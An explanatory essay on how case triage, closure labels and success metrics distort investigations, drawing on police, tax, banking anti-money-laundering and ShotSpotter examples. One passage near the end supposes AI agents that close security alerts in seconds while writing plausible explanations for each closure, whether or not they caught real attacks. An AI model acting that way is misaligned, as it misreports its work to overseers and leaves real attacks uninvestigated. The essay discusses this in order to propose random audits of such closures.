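The researchers tested the equation on 931 other cases from 2016, then followed 7,947 cases that went through the tool in the first half of 2018. *Hold them or fold them* (McFadzien and Sherman, 2021) reports a later trial in which the police fully investigated a random selection of 788 cases, including those the tool would have closed.

| | Test sample | Live use | Randomised trial |
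|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 931 | 7,947 | 788 |
| Cases the tool selected | 289 (31%) | 3,427 (43%) | 360 (46%) |
| Solved, of those selected | 113 (39%) | 175 (5%) | 19 (5%) |
| Solved, of the rest | 26 of 642 (4%) | a small number | 3 of 428 (0.7%) |

In the test sample, police had solved 139 of the 931 cases, or 15%. If they had investigated only the 289 cases the tool selected, their hit rate would have been 39%, but they would have solved 26 fewer cases. McFadzien and colleagues report these 26 misses as 2.8% of the sample, which, like accuracy, looks good mainly because solved cases are rare. The misses are also 19% of the solved cases, a more useful figure for judging how many offenders would escape.

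This does not show that Kent was gaming its figures. Closing cases early raises the share of *investigated* cases that police solve, but the clearance rate is the share of all *recorded* crimes they solve, so it falls unless officers use the time they save to solve other crimes. *Target culture in Kent Police* (2013), a comment by the British think tank Civitas, lists the percentage of recorded crime detected among Kent's targets at that time. A force that wanted only to raise that percentage would have gained little from the tool alone.

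In live use, police solved only 5% of the selected cases. McFadzien and colleagues do not explain the drop, which may have several causes. Kent recorded 34.7% more crime in the year to March 2018, partly because it had improved its recording, and many of the extra cases may have been minor incidents with little evidence. But that increase is too small to account for a nearly eightfold fall.

The 2016 files may also have included cases in which officers made an arrest at the scene, and these might never have reached the control-room staff who used the tool in 2018. Olphin and colleagues removed burglaries that police solved during the initial investigation for this sort of reason, but the Kent paper mentions no such step. The detectives who read completed files may also have judged the evidence better than staff working from fresh reports. And investigators may have spent less time on each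 case.

The tool still ranked cases usefully. Police solved over 10% of cases with scores above 0.9, and they solved selected cases in the top quarter at 2.7 times the rate of those in the bottom quarter. In the randomised trial, police solved one in 19 of the recommended cases and one in 143 of the others.

The trial is the best evidence for closing low-scoring cases, because officers investigated them and still solved almost none. McFadzien and Sherman describe the result as an improvement in accuracy over the original tests. But the tool missed three of the 22 solved cases (14%), and with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 35%, so the trial cannot show whether the tool now misses a smaller share of solvable crimes than the 19% it missed in the test sample.

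Nearly all of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the tool. Kent's chief constable and two of its serving officers co-wrote the original paper, and the force helped fund the trial. McFadzien works at the Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing, a consultancy that lists similar tools for Dyfed-Powys, West Yorkshire, and Avon and Somerset on its *Research and Consultancy* page. An outside replication would be worth having, though such ties are common in police research and do not make the figures wrong.

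The centre says it builds each tool from the force's own data. Factors that predicted success in Kent in 2016 may not predict it elsewhere. Dyfed Powys Police's *Specification Schedule*, a tender for triage software, nevertheless listed Kent's eight factors as requirements in advance, while allowing for others. The force also asked for an audit function and a way for investigators to override the software.

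### The case for choosing solvable crimes

The argument for a solvability score is that a force with too few officers has to leave some crimes uninvestigated, and without a rule, the choice depends on which officer picks up the file and how busy that officer is. McFadzien and colleagues argue that a common set of questions treats similar victims alike and lets outsiders check the criteria. Olphin and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies, mostly outside policing, in which statistical predictions were almost always at least as good as expert judgement.

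Honesty is another good reason for early triage. The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing says it lets police tell victims frankly that their case is unlikely to be solved and refer them to other help. This works only if police do tell them, and HMICFRS found in 2021/22 that Kent Police did not always promptly inform victims that it would not investigate further.

The most important claim is that officers can use the time saved for more serious crime. On the trial's figures, closing the 428 low-scoring cases without investigation would have left three more minor crimes unsolved, which seems worthwhile if even a few of the hours saved went to serious violence. But McFadzien and colleagues did not measure where the hours went. If officers spent them on more minor cases with high scores, the force's hit rate would improve with little other benefit.

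A solvability score also predicts whether police will solve a case, rather than how much an investigation would help. Under Eck's triage hypothesis, the two differ. A case with a named suspect, a willing victim and forensic evidence scores about 0.93, but almost any officer could finish it in an afternoon. A case that scores 0.45 might benefit far more from a week of detective work. It would be better to rank cases by how much an investigation would help, but to estimate that, a force would need a trial in which some cases receive full investigations and others only basic ones.

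The argument for cutting investigation is simpler where it makes no difference. In a Cambridge thesis on pickpocketing, Sharp found no association between detectives' activity and whether cases were solvable, and estimated that withdrawing the surplus staff would save £2.5 million over five years. Sharp proposed a randomised trial to check the screening model first.

### Learning only from the chosen cases

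Because of selective labels, a tool like EBIT gradually spoils the data it needs. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues on selective labels.

Suppose a force receives 1,000 assault reports from victims who do not want a prosecution, and would solve 100 of them if it investigated them all. Its software closes 900, and officers investigate the other 100 and solve 10. If the force then retrains the software on these results and counts the 900 closed cases as unsolved, the success rate in the data will be 1% instead of 10%. The new version will give such cases even lower scores and close more of them. Its predictions will look very accurate, because nearly all the cases it scored low will have ended unsolved.

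Leaving out the 900 closed cases would probably not solve the problem, because the other 100 are unlikely to be typical. Supervisors may have picked them because the victim sounded convincing on the telephone or the suspect's name was familiar, and the software has no record of either. If the supervisors chose well and investigators solved 30 of the 100, a model trained on those cases would overestimate the chance of solving the rest.

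Investigating a random selection of the cases that the software would close avoids both errors. McFadzien and Sherman recommend doing this continuously, as a safety check. Some of these investigations will be fruitless, so a manager who cares only about this year's hit rate has no reason to approve them.

### Feedback loops

When the results of past searches decide where to search next, a small chance difference in the early data can keep growing. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, study this with an urn model from probability theory. The urn contains balls of two colours, one for each of two districts. Each day someone draws a ball and puts it back, and the district of that colour gets the day's only patrol. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

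In a simple example, North and South have the same amount of crime and start with one recorded crime each, and every patrol finds one crime. A coin toss sends the patrol north on the first day.

| Day | Recorded crimes, North : South | Chance of going north | Patrol goes | New record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 : 1 | 50% | North | 2 : 1 |
| 2 | 2 : 1 | 67% | North | 3 : 1 |
| 3 | 3 : 1 | 75% | North | 4 : 1 |
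| 4 | 4 : 1 | 80% | | |

The chance of this run is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or one in four, and the opposite run is equally likely. So in half of all cases, one district looks four times as criminal as its identical neighbour after only three days. Longer patrolling does not correct the record. With this starting point, the share of patrols going north eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%.

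None of this affects the hit rate, because a patrol finds as much crime in North as in South. The number of crimes found per patrol is the same whether the split is 50:50 or 80:20, so only the people of the two districts would notice the difference.

Ensign and colleagues prove that if the crime rates differ even slightly, the process eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime. With rates of 10% and 11%, the second district should get about 52% of patrols but eventually gets them all. Starting from ten recorded crimes in each district, however, its share would typically take about 1,400 more discovered crimes, or some 37 years of daily patrols, to reach even 60%. Over any period that matters to a police chief, chance and old records would affect patrols more than a difference this small.

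Patrols concentrate in one district faster when the districts differ more and when old records count for less. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in Oakland, California, using past police records and survey-based estimates of drug use, and let old records fade by 1% a day. One simulation paired the two districts with the most recorded incidents. In proportion to estimated drug use, the top district should have received 56.7% of patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving nearly all of them. Including crimes reported by residents weakened the effect but did not remove it.

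A simulation also tested PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts where crime will occur. Over 300 simulated years, the share of patrols the program sent to each area varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right level.

The correction discards some of the crimes patrols discover. If 80% of patrols go north, the police keep only 20% of the crimes they find there and 80% of those they find in the south. The record then grows at 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 per day in the north and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in the south, so the two districts look equal again. In the simulations, this brought both the urn and PredPol close to the right shares on average, without changing PredPol itself.

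These results come from models and simulations that assume patrols discover crime, and residents report it, in proportion to how much there is. Ensign and colleagues doubt this assumption and say their correction might not work if it is false. An insurer that retrains its software on confirmed frauds creates the same kind of loop. If it investigates mostly one clinic's patients, it will mostly confirm frauds at that clinic.

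### Tax audits and the size of the error

The choice of cases also depends on what the software predicts. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used statistical models since the 1970s to choose tax returns for audit. Black and colleagues asked what would happen if the models predicted the amount of unpaid tax instead of the probability of an error. They used 71,900 audits from 2010–14. The IRS had chosen these taxpayers at random, not because they looked suspicious, so the data avoid the selective labels problem.

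They trained several models on three quarters of the data. They then "audited" the 0.644% of taxpayers in the remaining quarter that each model ranked highest, matching the average audit rate in those years. They counted only errors above $200. A random forest is a flexible method that combines many decision trees, and linear discriminant analysis is a simpler method that resembles what the IRS has historically used.

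| Model | What it predicts | Hit rate | Revenue | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Chance of an error | 87.2% | $6.07 billion | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest | Chance of an error | 96.5% | $3.05 billion | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest | Amount of the error | 76.7% | $10.22 billion | $0.50 billion |

The model with the worst hit rate raised more than three times as much money as the model with the best hit rate, which raised the least. Revenue per dollar spent is also misleading here. The random forest that predicts errors raises about $38 per dollar and the one that predicts amounts raises $20, but the second brings in $7 billion more for an extra $0.42 billion in spending.

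The random forest that predicted errors chose nobody from the top 20% of incomes, because errors are easier to predict on the returns of people with low and middle incomes. High earners are more likely to understate their tax, and by larger amounts, but predictions about any one of them are less certain. Predicting the amount of understated tax, rather than whether a return had an error, moved audits towards high earners. Black and colleagues also used standard fairness methods to make the first model treat income groups more equally, and two of these methods cut revenue to below $0.7 billion.

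Predicting the amount of an error can raise less money than predicting the chance of one when the audit budget is fixed. The comparison above fixed the number of audits rather than their total cost, and an audit in the highest income group can cost 41 times as much as the cheapest kind. With a budget of $125 million, close to the estimated average for those years, ranking taxpayers by the amount of the error raised $2.2 billion, while ranking them by the chance of an error raised $3.7 billion.

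Ranking by the expected amount *per dollar of audit cost* raised far more, $21.1 billion, but almost all the audits fell on people with lower incomes. Their audits are cheap because the IRS does them by post and treats a failure to reply as an admission. Black and colleagues cite a study of such audits in which the IRS found up to 75% of taxpayers non-compliant because they did not reply, the letter never reached them or their answer was insufficient. Some of these people may have owed nothing. The cost figures also leave out the audited taxpayers' time and worry.

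Black and colleagues did not have the IRS's actual models, so their results show what a choice of target can do but don't measure the effect of the agency's own choice. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines the agency's practice more directly. The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so the study estimated it from names and places of residence, using a method that yields a range. It found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits* reports that the January 2023 version of the study put the gap in audit rates between 0.81 and 1.24 percentage points.

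Much of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, which the government pays to low-paid workers even if they owe no tax. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places* reports that Black taxpayers made 21% of these claims and faced 43% of the audits. Their audit rate was therefore about 2.8 times that of other claimants, and differences in who claims the credit cannot explain this disparity.

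Elzayn and colleagues attribute the disparity among claimants largely to a policy decision to look for overclaimed credits before other kinds of unpaid tax. If the software instead selected the same number of claimants by the size of their total underpayment, fewer of them would be Black and the IRS would detect more unpaid tax. Auditors would spend more time on business income and less on whether a claimant's children qualify. Each audit would also cost more, so an agency that judged itself by cost per audit would conclude that its performance had worsened.

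This looks like distorted optimisation rather than gaming. Nothing in the study suggests that officials chose the target to make their figures look better, or that they intended its racial effect. Kamath, Ng and Shanthikumar (2024) report that congressional leaders called for closer scrutiny of race in tax enforcement. In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings also suggested higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. That September he announced a substantial cut in postal audits of people claiming the credit.

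## Closing cases early, relabelling them or never opening them

An agency usually controls when it closes each case and how it labels the closed case. If it runs its own detection software, it also controls how many alerts reach an investigator. Any of these choices can improve a figure without better investigation, and some leave much clearer traces than others.

### Cleared without an arrest

American police can count a crime as solved, or "cleared", without arresting anyone, through what is called exceptional clearance. ProPublica's *When It Comes to Rape, Just Because a Case Is Cleared* explains that federal guidelines allow this when police have enough evidence for an arrest and know who and where the suspect is, but cannot make the arrest for reasons outside their control, such as the suspect's death. In rape cases, the usual reasons are that the victim does not want to cooperate or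 that a prosecutor declines the case.

Police use a different label, "unfounded", for reports they consider false or baseless. An unfounded report doesn't count as solved, but removing it from the number of crimes also raises the clearance rate. If a department receives 100 reports of rape and makes arrests in 20 of them, labelling 20 of the others unfounded raises its clearance rate from 20% to 25%.

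| What police do with the other 80 | Counted as solved | Counted as crimes | Clearance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them all open or suspended | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Label 30 unfounded | 20 | 70 | 29% |
| Clear 30 exceptionally | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Label 30 unfounded and clear 30 exceptionally | 50 | 70 | 71% |

The number of arrests is the same in every row.

In 2018 the news organisations ProPublica, Newsy and Reveal analysed more than 70,000 rape cases from over 60 police agencies. Nearly half of the agencies that provided records had cleared more rapes by exceptional means than by arrest in 2016. Baltimore County reported clearing 70% of its rape cases but made arrests in only about 30%. Austin, Texas, cleared 51% and made arrests in 17%, according to Scripps (2018). Oakland cleared 60%, with more than three exceptional clearances for every arrest, so fewer than 15% of its cases can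 have ended in arrest.

These shares do not prove that any particular clearance was improper. Austin's police chief, Brian Manley, said the number was high because so few victims decide to cooperate. A careful department with many reluctant victims could have the same figures as one that clears cases improperly, and someone would have to read the case files to tell them apart.

The reporters did this for one case in Baltimore County. A detective in a neighbouring county had spent nearly a year gathering evidence that a man had sexually abused a 13-year-old girl, but had to hand the case over because the motel involved was outside her area. The Baltimore County detective who took over did not interview the suspect. After several unanswered calls to the girl's family, he wrote that he intended to suspend the investigation. About two weeks later he closed it as exceptionally cleared. The following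 month, police in Wisconsin arrested the same man on charges involving a 16-year-old, to which he pleaded not guilty.

When the reporters asked about the file, the department said it had not had probable cause for an arrest, which means the case did not qualify for exceptional clearance. The label in the detective's letter, "suspended", would have been accurate but would not have raised the clearance rate. Nothing in the file shows that he chose exceptional clearance to raise the rate.

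The evidence of a motive is better in Austin. Sergeant Elizabeth Donegan, who supervised the Sex Crimes Unit for nine years, said a commander twice told her to change the codes on suspended cases because Austin was below the national average for exceptional clearances. She said she never did. She left the unit in 2011, and the next year the share of rapes cleared exceptionally rose by more than 50%.

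If Donegan's account is right, the order was an attempt at gaming, because a comparison of figures prompted it, not the evidence in the cases. The department agreed that the jump was real but said it had been correcting cases wrongly marked as suspended. Manley called Donegan trustworthy and described the dispute as a difference of opinion about how to clear cases. A later audit, reported in Newsy's *Case Cleared*, found that Austin had cleared rapes improperly, which made its clearance rate look higher. The audit supports Donegan about the labels but does not establish why anyone chose them. The department did have a use for a high rate. In June 2016 Manley asked the city council for more money with slides showing that clearances for violent crime "far exceed" the national average.

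Exceptional clearances are fairly easy to trace, because they have their own code in police records. The newer federal reporting system, which about 40% of agencies used in 2018, separates them from arrests and requires a reason. Unfounded reports were much harder to find, because the same system did not collect them. Prince William County in Virginia had none in the federal data for 2016, though it had classified nearly 40% of rape cases as unfounded in its internal records. After the reporters asked questions, its police chief ordered a review of 39 unfounded cases from 2017, which found that the department had wrongly classified more than 10% of rape cases as unfounded. According to Newsy, the FBI then sped up a change that should require police to disclose unfounded cases.

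Corey Rayburn Yung, a law professor whom ProPublica interviewed, points out that rape figures also lack an outside check, whereas researchers can compare murder figures with death records and robbery figures with insurance claims.

### Houston's "lack of personnel" code

In 2016 the Houston Police Department introduced the code SL, for "Suspended – Lack of Personnel". According to FOX 26 Houston's *Houston Police Department release final report on suspended case investigation*, the department wanted to know why officers were suspending non-violent crimes so that it could return to them when it had more staff, but officers used the code for all kinds of crime. ABC News' *Houston Police trying to contact victims after 4,017 sexual assault cases* reports more than 264,000 suspended cases, including over 4,000 sexual assaults and at least two homicides. An independent committee later counted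 more than 268,000.

The code reduced the number of open cases waiting for an investigator. It would also have raised any success rate that the department calculated only from the cases it investigated. It did not raise Houston's clearance rate, because a suspended case does not count as solved.

The explanations so far describe bad management rather than gaming. The acting chief, Larry Satterwhite, blamed poor communication by the department's leaders. ABC News' *Committee says lack of communication, training led to thousands of dropped cases* reports that the committee also blamed training, inconsistent protocols and an ineffective records system. Houston Landing's *Panel* adds that the department had no consistent way of classifying cases and had given many the wrong status.

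By using the SL code, officers at least recorded the real reason for dropping these cases, so the department could search for them. Houston Police Department's *HPD Use of the SL Code* describes the case reviews and contact with victims that followed. If the officers had written "no leads" or "unfounded", somebody would have had to reread hundreds of thousands of files to find the same problem.

### Choosing the closing date

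An annual target gives an agency a reason to care about when a case closes as well as how. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) studied this in American job-training agencies between 1987 and 1989. The agencies could earn awards for their results and had some freedom over when to report a trainee as finished.

Suppose an agency earns an award if at least 60% of the trainees it reports as finished this year have jobs. By the last week of the year, 100 trainees have completed their courses and 55 of them have found work. If the agency reports all 100, it scores 55% and gets nothing. If it waits until the new year to report nine of the unemployed trainees, it scores 55 out of 91, or 60.4%, and gets the award.

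The nine will count against the agency next year, but it can also choose a good time to report them. An agency with 70 successes among 100 trainees could report 16 old failures as well and still score 60.3%. One that is certain to miss the target might as well report every failure it has, since they can no longer hurt it. In both cases the figures depend partly on when the agency reports its failures, so comparing one year with the next would show changes in performance that never happened.

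Courty and Marschke asked whether moving the dates was just an accounting matter, which would not hurt trainees, or whether it took resources, such as staff time, away from useful work. They found that it had a negative effect on the organisation's true goal, so some of the harm fell on trainees.

In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke proposed comparing the correlation between a measure and the goal before and after the measure starts to count. If the correlation falls, they infer gaming, and data from a public organisation fitted this prediction. But they use "gaming" broadly, for any dysfunctional response to incentives. The correlation could also fall because people optimised for the measure at the expense of the goal, thinking this was what their employer wanted.

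The same opportunities exist wherever investigators have a deadline and control the closing date. A detective unit with an annual target for the share of closed cases that it solved could close its solved cases in December and its unsolved ones in January. A unit judged on its average time to close can keep the average down by leaving old cases open. If it has closed ten cases in 20 days each, closing one more that has been open for 400 days raises its average from 20 days to about 55.

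The usual sign of gaming is a cluster of closures just before the reporting date, or an unusual number of failures just after it. This is weaker evidence than a false label, because honest people also finish outstanding cases at the end of the year.

### Capping alerts at U.S. Bank

American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Software raises alerts, and investigators decide whether each one justifies a suspicious activity report. U.S. Bank, then the country's fifth largest, limited the number of alerts to what its investigators could handle. The evidence is unusually good because the bank's parent company agreed to the facts in the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* as part of a deal to defer prosecution.

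The bank began using a program called SearchSpace in 2004. One part of it scored every transaction for how unusual it was for the customer. On the vendor's recommendation, the bank had it produce a fixed number of alerts a month, instead of every alert above a certain level of risk. Although the bank was growing, it cut this number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009. In its memos, the bank typically explained that investigators should concentrate on a second part of the program, a set of 22 rules that were more likely to find suspicious activity.

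That choice would have been reasonable if the bank had followed up what the rules found, but it also capped the six rules that produced the most alerts. In June 2013 more than 57,000 customers triggered alerts for wire transfers (some perhaps counted twice), and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes another limit. Once an account had triggered an alert, the rules could not flag it again for 90 days, however suspicious its activity became. A review of just three rules found that this limit had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating.

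The bank knew it was missing suspicious activity because each month its staff investigated a few alerts that fell just below the cut-off. By October 2009 they had investigated 47, and 17 of these had led to a suspicious activity report. That is 36%, though the figure in the internal memo is 26%. In November 2011 the employee in charge of the tests reported that this rate averaged between 30% and 80% for the four rules tested.

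Staff wanted to lower the cut-offs, but the bank had only about 30 investigators. In April 2012 it stopped the tests instead. According to the minutes, most of the suspicious customers below the cut-off would eventually rise above it, but in the small analysis behind this claim, fewer than half did. According to the agreed facts, the bank stopped mainly because the tests kept finding suspicious activity that it was not going to deal with.

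Later that year, a new head of anti-money-laundering work ordered an end to the fixed limit on unusual-transaction alerts. In February 2013 the bank replaced the limit with fixed score thresholds chosen to produce about the same number of alerts. Monthly alerts then ranged from 380 to 610. Anyone who checked only for a numerical cap would have concluded that the bank had fixed the problem.

After its regulator intervened, the bank re-examined six months of transactions without the old limits. This produced 24,179 more alerts and led to 2,121 late reports, covering transactions worth $719 million. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of those reports, covering $318 million, to suppressed alerts. The penalties totalled $613 million (MPR News, *U.S. Bank fined $613M for charges relating to money laundering protections*, 2018). The bank also spent more than $200 million on improvements and increased its compliance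 staff to 540.

Capping the number of alerts improved the figures for costs and queue size, which always matched the staff available. A cap can also raise the hit rate, since it keeps only the most suspicious alerts. The clearest sign of the cap was that the number of alerts stayed near 500 a month regardless of what customers did.

The bank's conduct fits the definition of gaming, at least from when it stopped the tests. Its managers knew that the limits hid suspicious transactions, and they concealed the limits from the regulator. One manager described the programme as using "smoke and mirrors". The internal memos and misleading minutes are stronger evidence than FinCEN's finding of a "willful" violation, because in civil cases that term includes reckless disregard.

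### Transactions that TD Bank never screened

TD Bank's American business avoided many alerts by leaving transactions out of its monitoring software. According to the facts the Justice Department set out with the bank's 2024 guilty plea, the software screened no domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (the network that carries wages and bill payments). It also left out transfers between TD accounts and most cheques. Between January 2018 and April 2024, 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value went unscreened, a total of $18.3 trillion. Many of these transactions were low-risk, so the total measures the gap in monitoring, not the amount of crime.

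In 2020 the bank extended two existing monitoring rules to Zelle, a service for payments between individuals, but it was practically impossible for Zelle payments to trigger them. The rules raised an alert when a personal account received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days, and the bank already limited personal Zelle activity to $10,000 in any 30 days. The following year, executives told the regulator that the bank was monitoring Zelle with these rules.

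Between 2014 and late 2022 the bank added no rules and removed at least nine. According to the agreed facts, almost all of its few changes reduced the number of alerts, as intended, and so lowered the cost of reviewing them. Each department had to keep its spending flat from year to year, and two senior anti-money-laundering executives praised themselves in their self-assessments for doing so.

One of the two executives also knew that an American bank had reached a settlement in February 2018 after it stopped testing below the threshold. The description matches U.S. Bank. The same executive assured an oversight committee that TD did such tests for every rule, but TD had practically stopped by then and tested only one of about 40 rules from 2018 to 2022.

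Transactions that never enter a bank's screening software do not appear in its alerts, hit rate or closing times. To find them, an auditor has to compare the transactions the bank processed with those it screened. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* puts the combined penalties at $1.8 billion and attributes $670 million in transfers by three money-laundering networks to the bank's failures.

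### Automated screening of British fraud reports

In England and Wales, limited staff meant that many fraud reports were never assessed by a person. From April 2013 a national centre called Action Fraud recorded the reports and passed them to the National Fraud Intelligence Bureau. *The scale and drivers of attrition in reported fraud and cyber crime* (Scholes, 2018) describes how software then linked reports that shared details, such as a bank account number. The software scored them by how many leads they contained, such as a suspect's telephone number or car registration. Other cases qualified for review under separate criteria, such as a loss above £100,000. Staff read only the cases that passed one of these tests, then decided which to send to a local police force or another agency.

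Scholes followed the reports made between April and September 2013. The approximate numbers below come from multiplying the published percentages.

| Stage | Share of the previous stage | Number of crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to Action Fraud | | 115,991 |
| Reached a human reviewer | 44% | 51,000 |
| Sent to police or another agency | 41% | 20,900 |
| Led to a recorded outcome, such as a charge | 16% | 3,300 |

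About 3% of reports therefore led to a recorded outcome. The true share may have been higher, because many police forces did not regularly send their results back.

Scholes concludes that the score identified cases worth investigating much better than the other criteria did, because more of the cases that reviewers sent out had passed it. But the reviewers were looking for leads and the score counted leads, so some agreement was inevitable. The software could also miss a good case if the victim had typed the account number in the wrong box.

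When police inspectors visited in 2018, the bureau was taking up to three months to process cases and had raised the threshold for review. HMICFRS's *Fraud* notes that staff would therefore not look at some cases the software had identified. Raising a threshold shortens the queue immediately, and victims whose reports fall below it are unlikely to know about the change. In a later inspection, HMICFRS called the bureau's computer system "not fit for purpose".

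One police force closed 96% of the cases it received from the bureau without taking further action, including some with good evidence and a named suspect. The staff who made these decisions said their job was to "reduce demand".

HMICFRS accepts that police have to prioritise, but it criticises forces that set up teams to fit demand to capacity without first measuring that demand. There is little sign that forces were trying to improve a fraud statistic. Only two of the 11 forces inspected had made fraud an explicit priority, and some could not say how many fraud cases they had sent for investigation. This looks more like the neglect of uncounted work that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. HMICFRS's *Police response to fraud* says that forces will receive a grade for their work on fraud for the first time in the 2025–2027 inspections. That should discourage neglect, but it also gives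 forces their first real reason to worry about how their fraud figures look.

### Security alerts and time to close

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computer networks for attacks. Because of the base-rate problem, most of its alerts are false, and managers often judge the team by how quickly it closes alerts. A fast response gives an intruder less time to do damage, but the average closing time mostly reflects how quickly the team closes false alerts.

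Suppose a centre receives 1,000 alerts a day, of which ten are real attacks. Analysts need five minutes to dismiss a false alert and four hours to investigate an attack, so they spend an average of 7.35 minutes per alert. If they instead dismiss every alert after five minutes, they miss every attack, but the average falls to five minutes and the team saves 39 hours of work a day.

This can happen without anyone intending it. An analyst who sees mostly false alerts may stop trusting any of them, as Axelsson warned, and a time limit discourages a second look. Until the damage comes to light, the centre counts a dismissed attack as another false alarm, so the record seems to confirm the analyst's judgement.

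TD Bank's investigators came under similar pressure. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts in 2018, when the bank was handling fewer than 60% within its own time limits. Internal reports marked the unit "red". In 2019 a senior executive questioned whether the programme had enough resources, and the head of anti-money-laundering replied in part with a plan to "scale back review or investigative rigor" and spend less of analysts' time on each investigation. (TD Bank neither admits nor denies the parts of this order that go beyond its guilty plea.)

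The unit turned "green" in 2020. FinCEN credits this to more staff, overtime and process changes, so it would be unfair to attribute it entirely to weaker investigations. But employees described the work of some outside contractors as "sub-par, shoddy, and incompetent". Clearing the alerts also created a second queue, of customers whose accounts the bank had decided to close. Between 2018 and 2021, these customers received more than $5 billion while their accounts were waiting to be closed. A colour rating based only on the first queue would not have reflected this.

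AI agents that investigate and close alerts make time to close even less informative. An agent that takes ten seconds per alert would cut the average in the earlier example from 7.35 minutes to ten seconds, whether it caught all ten attacks or none. It can also write a plausible explanation for each closure, so complete notes are no longer much evidence that anyone investigated the alerts. A manager would learn more by having experienced analysts reinvestigate a random sample of the agent's closures without seeing its conclusions. An agent that reliably dismissed false alerts could still be a great help, because analysts could then spend four hours on a real attack without worrying about the queue.

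### Justified and gamed closures

Most quick closures are probably justified. No organisation can investigate everything, and a case that stays open for years with nobody working on it doesn't help the victim. Even at U.S. Bank, the 24,179 extra alerts led to only 2,121 reports, about one for every eleven, so most of the additional work would have found nothing. Exceptional clearance also has a proper use. If a suspect has died and the evidence is strong, the police have solved the crime as far as anyone can, and counting the case as a failure would be odd.

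Whether a closure is justified depends partly on whether its label is true. A detective may have good reason to stop work when a victim withdraws. "Suspended" is an accurate label for that decision, but "cleared" would also mean that the police had enough evidence for an arrest. Anyone with the case file can check whether they did. Similarly, a good reason for closing a case on the last day of the reporting year should still apply the next day.

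When an organisation closes cases by rule or by software, its response to learning that it is dropping good cases matters most. U.S. Bank's first cap followed its vendor's advice and may have been an honest mistake. After the tests found suspicious activity in more than a third of the alerts just below the cutoff, the bank could have hired investigators, moved the cutoff or told its regulator that it could not keep up. Kent Police also used software to close cases, but it later had officers investigate a random selection of them, and the results are public.

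An organisation that never checks its closed cases is harder to judge, because it may sincerely believe that it is closing the right ones and will find nothing in its own figures to correct that belief. At least some of TD Bank's senior anti-money-laundering managers could not claim to have believed this, because they knew that the software did not screen domestic clearing-house transfers or most cheques. Houston's leaders may have a better claim, although they could have found in their own records that officers had used one code on more than a quarter of a million cases.

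## Choosing what counts as a success

Changing the definition of success can change every result at once, often before any work has begun, whereas closing a case early or under the wrong label changes only one. The people who write the definition may not intend to mislead anyone. New York City's gunshot detection contract is a useful example because auditors have published its formula for measuring success, some of the monthly figures used in it, and a second set of figures that gives a very different impression.

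### New York's gunshot formula

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones, more than 2,000 of them in New York, that picks up sudden loud noises. Software locates each noise and filters out those that are clearly not gunfire. Employees of the company, SoundThinking (called ShotSpotter until 2023), then listen to the recording, look at its waveform and decide, ideally within a minute, whether to alert the police.

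When the police department renewed the contract in 2021, it added a target. The company had to detect and locate 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covered, apart from shots with silencers or small-calibre guns. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, which the city's chief financial officer published in 2024, gives the formula for checking this:

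score = published alerts / (published alerts + missed incidents + false negatives).

Published alerts are those the company sent to the police. Missed incidents are confirmed shootings that the system did not detect. False negatives are shootings that it detected but that the software or a reviewer dismissed as some other noise. In February 2022 Manhattan had 105 alerts, 25 missed incidents and five false negatives, so the score was

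105 / (105 + 25 + 5) = 78%.

This formula resembles recall, the share of real shootings that the system catches, except that it counts every alert, including any for fireworks. The system could therefore have reached 90% either by catching that share of real shootings or by raising enough false alerts to make up for the shootings it missed.

| Manhattan, February 2022 | Alerts | Missed incidents and false negatives | Score |
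|---|---|---|---|
| Actual figures | 105 | 30 | 78% |
| 17 of the 30 lost shootings become alerts | 122 | 13 | 90% |
| 165 extra false alerts | 270 | 30 | 90% |

In the last row, the system detects no more shootings than before. The company meets the target whenever it sends at least nine alerts, true or false, for every shooting it misses. An extra alert never lowers the score, even if the reviewer who sends it can't tell whether the sound was a gunshot or a firework.

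The audit does not report that anyone padded the figures like this. The company also lost no money over its February score, because the target took effect in March 2022. Since then, if the company misses the target for a borough in at least two months of a quarter, it owes the city two weeks' fees for that borough. It gave up fees for the second and third quarters of 2022, when only Manhattan was below target. It would have kept the third-quarter fees if it had sent 25 more alerts in September. It could not have known the exact number in advance, but a company determined to pad its score would probably have sent them.

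The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* (2024) says the contract gives the company a "strong incentive" to over-report loud noises. The formula does reward over-reporting, although two weeks' fees for one borough is a fairly small sum. A good score may be worth more to the company when the contract comes up for renewal.

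### Confirmed, unfounded and unconfirmed alerts

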